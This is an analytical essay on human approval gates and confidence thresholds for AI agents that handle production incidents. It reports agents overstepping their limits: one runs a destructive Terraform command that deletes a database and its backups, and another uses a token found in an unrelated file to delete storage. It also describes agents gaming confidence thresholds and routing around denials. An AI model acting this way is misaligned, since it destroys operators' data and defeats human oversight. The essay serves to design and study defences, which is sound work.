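Calibration error and AUROC don't show how much a company gains or loses by acting on an agent's confidence. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a score that does. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t), and declining to answer earns 0. With G = 1 and L = t / (1 − t), the formula L / (G + L) gives t, so this is the same threshold as before. The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) supposes that the agent answers whenever its stated confidence s is at least t, and averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

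score = s if the answer is right, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

A wrong diagnosis scores −0.67 if the agent reported 0.76 confidence and −3.6 if it reported 0.99. An agent gets the highest expected score by reporting its confidence honestly. For example, an agent that is right 76% of the time averages 0.42 if it always reports 0.76, but −0.12 if it always reports 0.99, which is worse than never answering.

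By this measure, accepting or rejecting work based on a model's stated confidence can be worse, averaged over all thresholds, than rejecting everything. This was true when King and colleagues simply asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rate agents' completed work. Its ratings scored −0.04 on software problems, −2.48 on office tasks and −2.17 on tasks needing specialised skills. Their graph method, with its best model, scored 0.37, 0.08 and 0.14. Those scores are much better but, as with the Brier score, using the average success rates alone would have given about the same result.

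The standard score weights all thresholds equally, but the shop cares mainly about 0.33 and 0.95. Wu and colleagues allow other weightings, and a company where a few actions are dangerous should probably put most of the weight on the highest thresholds.

An agent still needs a confidence threshold even if it has been told the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, but that they failed to decline when the penalty made declining the better choice. Ordinary code, rather than the agent, should therefore compare the confidence figure with the threshold.

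### Two teams' accounts of their gates

Kiro is Amazon's AI coding tool, and the team that runs its servers uses it to investigate server faults. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with the evidence and a recommended next step. It had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a change in capacity. The on-call engineer read the report, chose which of the two to pursue, and gave a one-sentence instruction.

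The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can put gates on the rest. It has read-only access to the company's cloud accounts, and every claim it posts links to the query behind it. When a judgement is ambiguous, the system asks models from three companies and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. The agent has also started to draft repairs, which a person must review.

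The post describes the team's own product and is partly an advertisement. The speed is believable, but a fast diagnosis can still be wrong. The division of labour is more useful to other companies. Nearly all of the work is reading, so requiring human approval for everything else rarely interrupts people.

LegalZoom's *Earning the Right to Act* describes a stricter gate for an agent that corrects customer records. The language model has no tool for changing a record, so it can only propose a change, which appears in a chat thread with buttons to approve or reject it. Only members of an authorised group can approve, and in the stricter version the approver must not be the person who made the proposal. The system then rereads the record and rejects the change if the record has changed since the agent read it. This last check is useful for diagnoses too, because a situation model can go out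 of date within minutes of the agent writing it.

Unlike the threshold above, LegalZoom's incident agent uses confidence to decide how to present its findings. With high confidence, it can present a proposed change as a fix. With medium confidence, it must label a draft as speculative, and with low confidence, it can give only findings, unknowns and suggestions. No confidence level lets it change the live system. In its fully autonomous modes, the agent is read-only by default because the company can't be sure of reaching an approver at the right moment. LegalZoom acknowledges that every approved change has to wait for a person, and that requiring two people is hard on a small on-call team.

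Some teams put human review later, after agents have written a fix. At LaunchDarkly, agents investigate an alert, write a plan, have another agent review it, open a proposed code change and tag the on-call engineer. The engineer sees a finished fix, which saves time but makes it less natural to question the diagnosis.

### A gate that failed

In February 2026 an agent told the engineer Alexey Grigorev that it was going to run a destructive command, and he found its reason convincing and let it proceed. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a state file listing what exists. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of the existing systems and began to create them all again.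 He noticed, stopped it, and asked the agent to delete the duplicates.

While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder across and told the agent where it was. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the live system. It then said it would switch to Terraform's "destroy" command, since Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this looked logical. The command deleted his course platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later from a copy he could not see.

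The agent's argument assumed that the state file listed only duplicates. Neither the agent nor Grigorev checked this, and the explanation didn't mention it. A list of what the command was about to delete would have been far more useful to Grigorev than the reason for running it. He now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself, and he tests a restored backup each night.

### Other ways gates fail, and what the remedies cost

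People who see too many requests approve them by habit. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five actions a day with one who gets five hundred, and argues that the second will end up approving a harmful action without reading it. This conclusion comes from modelling, not from a study of reviewers.

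The obvious remedy is to ask less often, using the thresholds above to choose which requests to drop. The shop would have to accept that some bad rollbacks will go through unreviewed. It could also occasionally add a diagnosis it knows is wrong to the queue to measure q. This takes reviewers' time and may annoy them, but without it the shop can only guess at q, and whether the gate is worth having depends on q.

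An agent may also write its report after it has settled on an action. Matsnev suggests that the agent then has an incentive to justify the action instead of criticising it, which would explain some of the overconfidence in self-reported figures. Mythos 5's answers followed the same pattern, acknowledging possible harm less and less as its plan progressed. The shop can require the agent to file its diagnosis, rival explanations and confidence before it proposes a repair, and have a separate model score them. This requires an extra model call and adds some delay, and the agent may have to file again whenever new evidence changes the diagnosis.

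Steps that seem only to gather information can change the system. Probing, one of Liu and colleagues' three ways to gather evidence, works by acting on the system, and a test payment sent to see whether checkout works may charge a real card. Even a command that runs a routine setup script can execute whatever the script contains. In Grigorev's case, the step that led to the damage was unpacking an archive, and few people would have thought to require approval for that. Read-only credentials are a better safeguard than a list of supposedly safe commands, but they make some causes harder to confirm. The checkout agent lacked permission to read the live connection limit, so an engineer had to check it.

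If the agent may act once its stated confidence reaches 0.95, any reward for finishing repairs also rewards it for stating 0.96. Developers can accidentally create the same problem by adjusting the prompt until fewer repairs are blocked. The shop can keep the threshold out of the agent's instructions, get the confidence figure from a model that isn't rewarded for approvals, and check for an unusual number of diagnoses just above the threshold. It also has to keep recalibrating the figure against outcomes. LegalZoom's design avoids much of the problem because a higher figure never gives the agent permission to act, but it gives up the time that automatic rollbacks would save.

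Finally, an agent may be able to bypass the approval gate. In April 2026 an agent working for the car-rental software company PocketOS met a credential mismatch in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent found the access token it needed in an unrelated file, and the company lost its live database and backups. A similar weakness was at issue when the Financial Times linked Kiro to an interruption of an Amazon cloud service in December 2025. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon blames the role, not the AI, and has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

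Narrow, short-lived credentials make such detours harder, but they require more administration and mean that agents stop more often for lack of access. The shop should also make a refusal apply to the goal as well as the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another path when someone denies a request, so an agent forbidden to restore the database might try to empty and refill its tables instead.
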